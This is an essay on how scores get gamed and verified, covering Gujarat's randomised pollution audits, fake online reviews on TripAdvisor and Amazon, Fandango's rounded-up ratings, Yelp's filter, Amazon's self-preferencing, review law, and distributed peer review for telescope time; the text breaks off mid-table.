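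The scheme barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years running, and the board could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed a false report. But prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Manufacturers asked the court to abolish the scheme, partly because the board did nothing with the reports. The court refused in 2010 and ordered that the data must not "collect dust in the archives", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

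### How the trial worked

The researchers ran the trial with the board in 2009 and 2010. It covered all 473 plants they identified as subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. A random draw put 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
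- A central pool, which the researchers had raised money for, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees whatever the readings showed.
- Technicians from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and sampled the same pollutants at the same spots. The colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this class, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked.
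- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat measurement from the auditor's reading for each of nine pollutants, divided the difference by the standard deviation of the repeat measurements, and averaged the results. They kept the plus and minus signs, so honest measurement errors tended to cancel out and consistent underreporting lowered the average.

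Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers did not warn the auditors about these visits or pass the results to the board, so the visits show what auditors reported when they had no reason to expect a check.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest results are for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit.

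| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, but the repeat measurements did not. Both would have clustered there if the cause had been innocent, such as plants no longer cleaning up once they were just legal, or officials setting the limit at a level most plants already met. The repeat measurements also showed more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported. An auditor who wanted to please a client had no reason to hide a very low reading, so auditors were probably often writing down a safe figure without measuring anything.

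Plants knew in advance when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day. This might explain part of the gap between the two sets of readings, but it could hardly explain the narrow cluster. It also can't explain why reports changed under the new system, where plants had the same advance notice.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new system. Auditors under the old system understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the new system removed nearly 70% of that. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, 0.30 standard deviations is about 60 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment, where the legal limit was 30.

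Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when working under the new system. The reform therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. When the researchers compared each firm's reports with the repeat measurements, they again found less understatement under the new system, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

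### What the plants did about it

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had emissions measured at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network the four economists belong to, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

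Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The board's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor.

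The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, which is only just distinguishable from chance. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were real, because those plants had a record of violations.

### Why the control group matters

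If the board had moved every plant to the new system in 2009, reported pollution would have risen because auditors had stopped understating it. Comparing the audit reports from before and after would have made the reform look like a failure, even as the waste water got cleaner.

Repeat measurements before and after would have avoided that mistake but not others. In the year before the trial, the board had run a campaign to make plants install air-pollution equipment and had ordered over 40% of the sample to install something. In a before-and-after comparison, the effects of that campaign could have looked like effects of the new audits. The trial compared two groups that the campaign had reached to a similar extent, and other events of those two years should have affected both groups alike.

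Even with random assignment, about three plants in ten filed no audit report in a given year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to file. But filing rates were similar in the two groups, and the final emissions survey included plants that had not filed.

### Which change did the work

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately. When bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old one. This suggests that the bonuses mattered, but the evidence is weaker than for the main result because every auditor under the new system became eligible at the same time.

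The costs suggest that pay was only part of the explanation. The researchers estimated that travel and laboratory work added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit. In the first year, auditors earned 45,000 rupees whether they took the readings or invented them, so inventing them saved 26,000. Even in the second year, the most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more than the least accurate. On those averages, it was still more profitable to cheat, unless auditors feared losing future work or their certificates because of the repeat measurements.

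Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. A plant can top up a flat fee with a bribe if nobody checks the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even with some checks. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory bill will have trouble doing the job.

A later reform in Italy better isolated the effect of assigning auditors. Mayors there chose the auditors who checked their towns' accounts until a 2011 law replaced their choice with a random draw. The law was part of an austerity package whose other provisions took effect immediately, but each town switched to the draw only when its current auditor's term expired (Accounting Today, *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*). Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could therefore compare towns that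 had switched with those that had not.

Towns with randomly assigned auditors improved their budget surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they raised more tax. The effects were largest where the mayor had been most likely to influence the auditor. They were also larger when the auditor had more expertise. Vannutelli reads this as a possible trade-off, in which an auditor the mayor didn't choose is more independent but knows less. Budget results are a less direct test than a second measurement, though, because they don't show whether the audits became more accurate.

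In a companion experiment in Gujarat, the researchers got less impressive results when they increased government inspections at some plants without changing who hired the auditor. In their grant report on Grantome, a database of research grants, they call the resulting improvements costly, because the board had to inspect and threaten many more plants to get a few to clean up.

### Scores that nobody can measure twice

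The Gujarat remedy relied on repeat measurements that did not depend on anyone's opinion. Many scores, including Libor submissions and credit ratings, have no such check. Such scores could still use random assignment and pooled fees, and the board that Congress considered for credit ratings would have assigned the raters. But every assigned auditor in Gujarat also faced repeat measurements, so the trial can't show how well assigned raters behave when nobody can check their work.

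### What Gujarat kept

In 2012, the board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking. The audits existed by court order, so the High Court also had to approve the changes, and it did so in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits whom, according to J-PAL. Plants still pay for the audits, but the fee is fixed.

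The board did not adopt the on-site rechecks. As of 2019, its officials were still reviewing the audit reports instead of sending anyone to measure again. No official gave 3ie a reason, but 3ie suggests in its brief that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, could be to blame. The omission is serious because, without repeat measurements, the board loses much of the deterrent and has no good way to find out whether the auditors are still honest. Duflo and colleagues had warned that even the full package might weaken over time, for instance if the technicians began colluding with the auditors.

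India has since adopted the idea in national law, also in partial form. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. They require auditors to be assigned at random and bar auditors with family or financial ties to the company. But they also list audits assigned by the company behind a project among an auditor's functions, and it is unclear how that fits with random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest that payment can create.

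The scheme has been slow to start. The ministry did not choose an agency to certify and monitor the auditors until March 2026, when it chose the National Productivity Council, according to the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. The council belongs to the commerce ministry. In late May, it was still telling prospective auditors that application forms would be available soon.

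## Shops and review sites that host ratings of what they sell

A second technician in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again, but nobody can repeat a hotel guest's night to check the rating. Review sites instead average the star ratings of many customers and assume that one dishonest customer will make little difference.

Several parties have a financial interest in that average. A hotel can post favorable reviews of itself. The site that publishes them may take a commission on bookings or sell the hotel advertising. A shop such as Amazon also sells its own brands alongside those of other sellers and decides the order in which they appear. The evidence of wrongdoing is strong for the businesses under review but much more mixed for the sites.

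### Hotels that review themselves and their neighbours

In 2011, anyone with an email address could review a hotel on TripAdvisor. The booking site Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, used this difference to estimate the amount of faking without deciding whether any particular review was fake. They collected the reviews of 2,931 hotels in medium-sized American cities from both sites.

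The average hotel had 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia, but that gap alone proves little because the sites may attract different travellers. The researchers therefore asked whether the gap varied with a hotel's incentive to cheat. A fake review helps only one hotel, while getting caught can hurt every hotel with the same owner, so someone who owns a single independent hotel has less to lose. When an executive at the Clare Inn in Ireland solicited favourable reviews, TripAdvisor put a red warning badge on the hotel and removed reviews from others in the same group.

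The reviews fitted this prediction. Relative to Expedia, the share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor was 2.4 percentage points higher for independent hotels than for chain hotels, and 3.1 points higher for hotels with small owners than for those whose owners had several hotels. These differences add up to 5.5 points, or about seven extra five-star reviews for a hotel with the average total of 120 reviews. Hotels within half a kilometre of an independent hotel with a small owner had about six more one-star and two-star reviews than isolated hotels.

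The bad reviews are more convincing evidence of fakery than the good ones. TripAdvisor's users might like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which would explain the extra praise. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for them to dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door. But the method only measures differences between types of hotel, so if every hotel on TripAdvisor had faked ten reviews, Mayzlin and colleagues would not have detected them.

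Requiring reviewers to have made a booking makes each fake review more expensive and ties it to a credit card. Registries of AI agents that accept feedback without proof of a transaction lack this safeguard. The requirement works less well when the seller reimburses the reviewer.

### Five stars for a refund

Amazon labels a review "Verified Purchase" if the reviewer bought the product there. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) documented how sellers obtain that label for fake reviews through private Facebook groups. It found about 23 such groups on an average day in 2020, with around 16,000 members each.

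The seller posts a picture of the product. The recruit finds the product by searching for suggested keywords instead of following a link, to avoid Amazon's detection software. The recruit then buys it, waits about ten days, and posts a detailed five-star review, preferably with photographs. The seller refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid a commission, averaging $6.24.

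Suppose a gadget sells for $30 and costs $10 to make, and Amazon keeps 15% of the price. A seller who refunds the buyer's $30 in exchange for a review receives $25.50 from Amazon, so the review costs the seller $4.50 plus the gadget, or $14.50. Amazon earns $4.50 whether the sale is genuine or staged.

Sherry He and colleagues followed about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. The number of new reviews each week roughly doubled, and the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. The ratings fell back within two to four weeks, but sales stayed higher for longer. Many sellers had also cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so not all of these gains can be attributed to the fake reviews.

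In mid-March 2020, Amazon deleted reviews at a much higher rate than usual, and sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during this purge got little or no boost in reviews. They had behaved like the other sellers in most other ways, so they made a good comparison group. Using this comparison, *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, estimated that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%.

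Eight weeks after sellers stopped buying reviews, the average weekly rating had fallen from 4.4 to 4.1, with many more one-star reviews. Sales fell too, and new products showed the same pattern. Ratings were bound to fall somewhat once the bought reviews stopped arriving, but they ended up lower than before the campaign, as one would expect if disappointed customers were writing the new reviews. These results suggest that buying reviews is not harmless, contrary to some economic theory, which suggests it could be because the sellers with most to gain might be those with good products that nobody has tried yet.

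Amazon eventually deleted about half the reviews of these products, and He and colleagues thought it had targeted the deletions well. But the deletions took more than 100 days on average, while the average Facebook campaign lasted 23 days. By the time the reviews disappeared, the seller had made the extra sales. The products also kept most of their improved position in Amazon's search results for at least two months after the campaigns ended.

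Amazon may have delayed because a platform can profit when fake praise makes people buy more or pay more. It could also have been acting cautiously, since quick deletions may remove honest reviews. The March purge shows that Amazon was able to block many fakes quickly, but not how many honest reviews it removed with them.

### Fandango rounds up

A review site can have a financial stake in what it reviews without selling it. TripAdvisor and Expedia had the same owner when Mayzlin and colleagues collected their data, and 35% of TripAdvisor's revenue came from advertising that sent readers to Expedia. Fandango, an American website, was more directly involved in sales because it displayed star ratings for films beside the cinema tickets it sold. Its parent company, NBCUniversal, also owned a film studio.

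In 2015 the statistics site FiveThirtyEight examined Fandango's film ratings. Slashdot's *Why You Should Be Suspicious of Online Movie Ratings* quotes its finding that none of 209 films had fewer than three stars, and 78% had four or more. The code of Fandango's web pages, which contained each film's average to one decimal place, revealed part of the reason. The comedy *Ted 2* averaged 4.1, but Fandango displayed 4.5 stars.

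Fandango displayed ratings in half-star steps and always rounded averages up, whereas ordinary rounding raises some and lowers others.

| Actual average | Nearest half star | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If these five averages are equally common, ordinary rounding leaves the overall average at 4.2, while rounding up raises it to 4.4. Rounding up never adds more than 0.4 stars to a film's average, so it cannot account for everything FiveThirtyEight found. One film gained a full star, according to HuffPost's *Fandango's Movie Ratings Are Full Of Crap, Says FiveThirtyEight*. Scores were also high without rounding, perhaps partly because people who buy a ticket have usually picked a film they expect to like.

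BGR's *Why You Should Be Wary Of Online Movie Ratings, Especially On Fandango* reports that Fandango blamed a software bug and promised to fix it. That explanation may be true, but a ticket seller has little reason to look for an error that makes every film look better.

Outsiders caught Fandango's inflated star ratings because the site had left the true averages in its pages, where anyone could compare them with the stars displayed. If Fandango had rounded the averages before sending them to the browser, readers could have seen that its scores were suspiciously high but not why. FiveThirtyEight also released its data as a dataset called *fandango*, which lists 146 films with at least 30 fan reviews each, alongside their scores on other sites.

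### Does Yelp reward its advertisers?

Yelp publishes customer reviews of local businesses and earns most of its money by selling those businesses advertising. It uses software to select which reviews count towards a business's rating and moves the rest to a separate page. For years, business owners have complained that good reviews vanished, or bad ones reappeared, after they turned down a Yelp salesperson.

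Several businesses, including a furniture restorer, a dentist and an animal hospital, sued Yelp and accused it of extortion. In *Levitt v. Yelp* (2014), a US federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case. It reasoned that a business has no right to have favourable reviews appear on Yelp, so a threat to remove them unless the business buys advertising is at most hard bargaining. The businesses also alleged that Yelp had written bad reviews itself, but the court found too few supporting facts for that claim to proceed. The court held that the alleged conduct would not be extortion even if it had happened. It did not decide whether Yelp had manipulated reviews, although the ruling is often taken as proof that Yelp had not.

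Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, tested whether Yelp's review filter favours restaurants that advertise on the site. They were mainly studying review fraud by restaurants in the Boston area and used the reviews that Yelp filtered out as a stand-in for fakes, a method that would fail if the filter favoured advertisers. Such a filter would hide more of advertisers' one-star reviews than of other restaurants', or fewer of their five-star reviews. Luca and Zervas found no significant difference in either.

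This is good evidence in Yelp's favour, but the researchers acknowledged its limits. They could see which restaurants were advertising when they collected the data, but not which had advertised before or had refused to. They also tested only the filter, and a site could help an advertiser in other ways, such as by placing a flattering review at the top of the page. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, also investigated Yelp and closed the matter in January 2015 without taking action.

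The study reflected worse on the restaurants than on Yelp. Suspicious reviews were more common for restaurants that had weak reputations, were independent, or had close competitors, much the same pattern as among the hotels.

### The trouble with secret filters

Yelp's filter removes about 16% of reviews, according to *how fake customer reviews do and dont work*, an article about the Amazon study. Yelp keeps the filter's rules secret, with good reason. If a site announced that it ignored reviewers with fewer than five earlier reviews, fakers would write five harmless ones first. The sellers in the Amazon study could only guess at the rules, but they were already adapting by asking recruits to wait before posting and choosing those with a history of reviews.

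But secrecy also protects an operator that cheats. Imagine a restaurant owner who refuses to buy an advertisement and loses three five-star reviews the next week. The filter may have had sound reasons to distrust those reviewers, or someone at the company may have removed the reviews out of spite. Nobody outside the company can tell which, so the score can't be verified the way Libor's average could.

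Yelp's case suggests that outsiders can partly check a secret review filter for bias. Luca and Zervas did not know the filter's rules, but they could compare how it treated advertisers and other businesses because Yelp left rejected reviews where readers could find them and labelled its current advertisers. Such a comparison can expose a general bias towards advertisers, though it would probably miss a favour done for one restaurant. Leaving rejected reviews visible also lets people who write fake ones learn which attempts failed.

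Amazon deletes reviews, so He and colleagues could study the deletions only because they had collected the reviews beforehand. Keeping rejected reviews visible may also benefit a platform's business. In laboratory experiments that He and colleagues cite, people trusted a platform more when it flagged fake reviews and left them up.

A regulator could also inspect the filter in confidence. That would keep the rules hidden from people who write fake reviews and could uncover individual favours, but readers would have to trust the regulator.

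### Amazon's search results and Amazon's own brands

A product's position in Amazon's search results is also a score, and it may matter more to sellers than its star rating. Amazon calculates that position, and its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, compete for the top places.

Two outside investigations found that Amazon's own products ranked unusually high on its site. In 2021 the news site The Markup analysed thousands of popular searches and found that Amazon often put its own brands, and products sold exclusively on its site, above competitors with better ratings. For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay used a browser extension to record what real shoppers saw. They found that Amazon's brands ranked higher than products with similar observable features. The advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the boost a seller gets from paying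 for a sponsored listing.

Both are weakest in what they count as "similar", because Amazon knows things that outsiders don't, such as how often customers return a product, and a fair ranking could use that information in ways that happen to favour Amazon's brands. Internal documents are stronger evidence of intent. In October 2021, Reuters reported that documents from Amazon's Indian business described "search seeding", a technique for getting newly launched Amazon products into the first two or three search results. Amazon denied favouring its own brands.

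Supermarkets also give their own brands good shelf space, and few shoppers feel cheated. Search results are different because the shopper has asked a question and may take the order of the results as the answer. It is harder to say how much shoppers lose, since an own-brand battery at the top of the page may be cheap and work well.

Regulators have so far done more to restrict shops from favouring their own products than to prove that they do it. In 2022, Amazon settled a European Commission investigation by promising to treat all sellers equally when choosing the "featured offer", the one a shopper gets by pressing the main purchase button. The settlement included no finding that Amazon had broken the law. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which has applied to Amazon since March 2024, goes further and bans the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings.

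In the United States, the FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that it biased search results towards its own products over ones it knew were better. Most of the case concerns other allegations, particularly that Amazon punishes sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere. The judge let most of the claims proceed and moved the trial from October 2026 to February 2027.

### What review law covers

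The FTC's rule on reviews took effect on 21 October 2024. It bans fake reviews and paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, so the Amazon refunds would clearly break it. It also covers star ratings without text. According to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If each fake review counted as one violation, a thousand could in theory cost a seller $53 million.

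Section 465.6 of the rule bars a business from presenting a site it controls as a source of independent reviews when the site covers the kind of product the business sells. The FTC had already dealt with a clear case in 2017, when it charged two brothers who sold trampolines online. Their advertising cited endorsements from organisations the brothers had invented, with names like the Bureau of Trampoline Review.

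The section prohibits only the pretence of independence, so a company may review its own trampolines if it is open about who it is. It also excludes consumer reviews, so Amazon can host customers' opinions of Amazon Basics batteries without violating it. A different section, 465.7, applies to shops that hide bad reviews while implying that they show all or most reviews. Before the rule existed, the clothing company Fashion Nova did something similar, according to the FTC, by automatically publishing four-star and five-star reviews and holding back hundreds of thousands of lower ones. It paid $4.2 million to settle in 2022.

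British law requires more of sites that host reviews than the American rule, which does not hold a site responsible merely for hosting other people's fakes. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer protection rules came into force in April 2025, bans fake reviews and also requires anyone who publishes reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove them. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can itself decide that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A site as slow to remove fakes as Amazon was in 2020 would therefore face more legal risk in Britain than in America.

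The CMA also obtained commitments from the largest sites in 2025, at the end of an investigation under the older law. In January, Google agreed to put warnings on British businesses that it caught inflating their ratings. In June, Amazon agreed to tougher action against fake reviews and against sellers who attach a popular product's reviews to a different product. The FTC had considered specifically banning that last practice but left the ban out of its final rule.

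American enforcement began slowly, with FTC warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. In October 2026, a federal court halted Digital Forensics Corporation, a firm that sold help to victims of sexual blackmail, after the FTC accused it of false promises and deceptive reviews. In a much larger case, the fast-fashion retailer Shein agreed on 24 November to pay $100 million to settle FTC claims that it had suppressed negative reviews, among other practices, according to CBS News' *Shein to pay $100 million to settle federal claims* (2026). The settlement would forbid Shein from suppressing negative reviews.

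The size of that payment is a poor guide to what a company would pay for hiding bad reviews alone, because the allegations also covered late deliveries, customer service and the origin of Shein's cotton. Shein told the Associated Press that the agreement was not an admission of liability and that it disagreed with parts of the FTC's account (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). The settlement was still a proposal on 3 December, when *Shopped at Shein?* (Hooke, 2026) described the refunds customers might receive.

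### Reviews written by AI

Before chatbots, researchers hoped to detect fake reviews by their wording. In a well-known experiment, which Mayzlin and colleagues discuss, computer scientists hired people to write fake hotel reviews and found that genuine ones were more specific about room layouts. But the hired writers had never visited the hotels, whereas a hotel's own staff would know the rooms well. Today an AI model can also write a convincing review from a floor plan and a few photographs.

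In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Weiyao Meng and colleagues asked people to tell genuine product reviews from ones written by an AI model. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random. AI models given the same test did no better.

Most estimates of how common fake reviews are come from companies that sell detection tools, which benefit from high estimates. The Transparency Company examined 73 million reviews of American home, legal and medical services and reported in 2024 that nearly 14% were probably fake. It was highly confident that AI had written at least part of 2.3 million reviews, or about 3% of the 73 million. In 2025, Pangram Labs also estimated that about 3% of the reviews it examined of bestselling Amazon products were written by AI. More than 90% of the reviews it flagged had the "Verified Purchase" label.

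An AI-written review is not necessarily fake. Someone who bought a kettle may ask a chatbot to turn three blunt remarks into a paragraph. Under the FTC's rule, a review is fake if it misrepresents the reviewer's existence or experience, regardless of who or what wrote it. A detector that examines only the text can't establish whether it does, and neither can a purchase label if the seller has refunded the price.

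In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce detailed reviews from very little information. Some subscribers had used it to produce tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC's order barred Rytr from offering a tool for generating reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency cancelled the order, saying that its original complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the order burdened AI innovation.

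## Astronomers who rank one another's requests for telescope time

At several of the world's largest observatories, an astronomer who asks for telescope time must also assess a batch of competitors' requests. The observatory rejects the request of anyone who doesn't.

Observatories adopted this system, called distributed peer review, because panels of experts could no longer keep up with the number of proposals. ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, received 919 proposals in its first round in 2011. It now gets roughly 1,700 a year, with astronomers requesting more than seven times the observing time available. By 2019 it needed 158 reviewers on 25 panels.

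### A bonus for agreeing with everyone else

The astronomer Michael Merrifield had three weeks to assess 113 proposals from the European Southern Observatory (ESO) when he began looking for an alternative with Donald Saari, an expert on voting. In *Telescope time without tears*, Merrifield and Saari (2009) proposed sending each applicant a small batch of rival proposals. The applicant would rank them in the order the whole community would probably choose, and the observatory would combine the rankings into one list.

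Merrifield and Saari knew that applicants might cheat, so they added a reward. The observatory would compare each applicant's ranking of *m* proposals with the order of the same proposals in the combined list, and add up the differences in rank to get a total, *D*. The applicant's score as a reviewer is

*Q* = 1 − *D* / (*m*²/2, rounded down).

*Q* is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a complete reversal. As an example, they suggested moving an applicant's own proposal up a few places if *Q* was above 0.6 and down a few if it was below 0.3. In their simulation, 10% of reviewers ranked at random and 5% deliberately reversed the order, and both groups were fairly easy to identify from *Q*.

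More selective cheating is harder to catch. Suppose an applicant ranking ten proposals matches the consensus exactly, except that they move the best proposal from first to last. That proposal is nine places out and the other nine are one place out each, so *D* is 18 and *Q* is 1 − 18/50, or 0.64. The applicant has marked down their strongest rival and still earns the bonus. Real reviewers can't predict the consensus that well, so most who tried this would lose the bonus, but few would score as low as 0.3 because of one dishonest ranking.

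### From a trial at Gemini to most of ALMA

The Gemini Observatory tested this method in 2014 on proposals led by Canadian astronomers. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports some correlation between the applicants' ranking and the regular committee's grades, although the trial did not include the proposals the committee liked best. Gemini later used the method for quick, small projects, which it limits to 10% of its time, according to *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020). The US National Science Foundation piloted the method on 131 grant applications in 2013 but never published a report.

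ALMA first tested the method on 249 proposals in a supplementary round (*Update on the Systematics in the ALMA Proposal Review Process*, 2022). It used the method for most proposals in 2021 and nearly all of them in 2022, keeping panels only for the largest projects. The figures below come from *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026).

| | Panels, 2019 | Distributed review, 2025 |
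|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 1,759 | 1,595 |
| Reviewers | 158 | 1,106 |
| Reviews | 10,702 | 15,931 |
| Reviews per reviewer | 68 | 14 |

ESO has been more cautious. It ran an experiment alongside its regular committee in 2018 and later had applicants judge the shorter requests. These make up about half of all proposals but only 20% of the observing time, according to Jerabkova, Patat and colleagues (2025). In the latest round they cover, applicants judged 344 proposals and panels judged 416. ESO now sets the length cutoff after the deadline, so astronomers can't shorten a request to choose who will judge it.

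The method has spread beyond astronomy. In Britain, applicants for time on the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers, must review up to five rival applications, according to the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* updated in June 2026.

ALMA and ESO kept the compulsory reviewing, but their published descriptions of the process mention no bonus for matching the consensus. Both rely more on the threat of disqualification. ALMA may disqualify the proposal of a reviewer who doesn't review in good faith, and under the rules in ESO's *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)*, reviewers must behave ethically or lose their own proposals. ESO's reviewers can also declare that they compete directly with a proposal, which ESO then takes off their list, but an applicant who meant to sabotage that competitor would presumably not declare the conflict.

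### How the results compare with expert panels

Carpenter and Corvillón compared eight rounds of panel review with five of distributed review, covering more than 20,000 proposals, and found that the broad patterns hardly changed. Under both systems, proposals from Europe and North America did better than average, and the winning proposals covered about 87% of the scientific topics submitted.

Reviewers often disagreed under both systems. When two applicants had read the same two proposals, they ranked them in the same order only 56% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. More than a quarter of proposals under distributed review received both the best and the worst possible rank. Before meeting, panel members agreed about as often as applicants did, and after discussion they agreed 63% to 71% of the time. The extra agreement after discussion doesn't prove better judgement, because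 separate panels given the same proposals can reach very different results.

This wasn't a controlled experiment, because ALMA began hiding applicants' names from reviewers when it switched systems. The study also compares overall patterns, not the results for individual proposals, and ALMA warns that the two systems might rank the same proposal differently. ESO compared the written comments, and applicants have generally found those from fellow applicants more useful than those from panels. That improvement is worthwhile, but it doesn't show much about whether the best proposals won.

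### What an applicant gains by marking down a rival

At ALMA, ten reviewers rank each proposal, each within a batch of ten. A reviewer who moves a rival from first to last worsens its average rank by 0.9, which could easily cause a proposal near the cut-off to be rejected. But each reviewer sees only ten of about 1,600 proposals, so their own proposal can overtake ten at most this way. Moving one of the ten to the bottom also raises the other nine by one place each. The gain is therefore small for most applicants, though it would be much larger if a dozen people were competing for one prize.

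People do respond to such incentives. In *Peer review and competition in the Art Exhibition Game* (2016), Stefano Balietti, Robert Goldstone and Dirk Helbing had volunteers create images and judge whether one another's images should be displayed. Competition made the images more varied but also led to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers.

It is unclear whether astronomers also sabotage their rivals' proposals. None of the four questions Carpenter and Corvillón set out to answer about ALMA's system concerned sabotage. Their data offer some indirect reassurance, since widespread sabotage should have made applicants agree less often than panel members did before discussion, and applicants did not agree less often. However, panel members may have had rivals too, and occasional sabotage of particular proposals would hardly affect the averages.

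Individual cheats are hard to catch because honest reviewers disagree so much. Ranking a proposal last when others ranked it first doesn't prove cheating, just as a Libor submission at the edge of the honest range didn't prove manipulation. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) presents a statistical test for strategic ranking that limits the risk of false alarms. The test worked well on data from an experiment designed to tempt people into ranking strategically. Volunteers in such an experiment have an obvious reason to cheat and little to lose, so astronomers may be harder to catch.

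### Rules that make lying pointless

Another approach is to remove the motive by using an impartial rule, under which no participant's input can affect that participant's own chance of being selected. Ordinary voting is not impartial. Suppose Ann has three votes, one of them from Ben, and Ben has two. If Ben switches his vote to somebody with no votes, he ties with Ann and may win the tie-break.

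In *Sum of Us* (2009), Alon, Fischer and colleagues studied votes in which participants may choose any number of others or nobody. They asked how well a rule can pick the people with the most votes if it is impartial, meaning that your own vote can't affect whether you win. They found that an impartial rule that leaves nothing to chance can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose Ann and Ben vote for each other, nobody else has any votes, and the rule picks Ann. If Ben withdraws his vote, he must still lose, even though he is now the only person anyone has voted for.

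The problem remains even when nearly everyone wins, as when the rule has to choose two people out of three. When nobody votes, the rule still leaves somebody out, say Zoe. The table shows what an impartial rule must then do if it can never leave out the only person with votes.

| Who votes for Zoe | Selected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Ann and Ben | Starting point |
| Ann | Ann and Zoe | Ann's own vote can't cost her a place, and Zoe has the only vote |
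| Ben | Ben and Zoe | The same argument for Ben |
| Ann and Ben | Zoe alone | Ann lost when only Ben voted, and adding her own vote can't help her; likewise for Ben |

The last row has only one winner, but the rule requires two, so no such rule exists. Alon and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of participants and winners, as long as not everyone wins.

### Splitting the group at random

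Assigning roles at random solves much of the problem. A coin toss decides whether each participant is a voter or a candidate, and the prize goes to the candidate with the most votes from the voters. Nobody can improve their own chances by lying, because voters can't win and candidates' votes don't count.

This rule selects someone who has, on average, at least a quarter as many votes as the favourite, the person with the most votes. Suppose the favourite has *v* votes in the whole group. The favourite has a one-in-two chance of being a candidate. Each supporter also has a one-in-two chance of being a voter, so when the favourite is a candidate, they receive an average of *v*/2 votes from the voters. The winner has at least as many votes as the favourite in those draws, so the winner's overall average is at least ½ × *v*/2, or *v*/4.

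Consider four astronomers. Ben, Carl and Dee vote for Ann, and Ann votes for Ben. There are 16 equally likely ways to split them.

| Result of the coin tosses | Ways | Winner | Winner's votes in the whole group |
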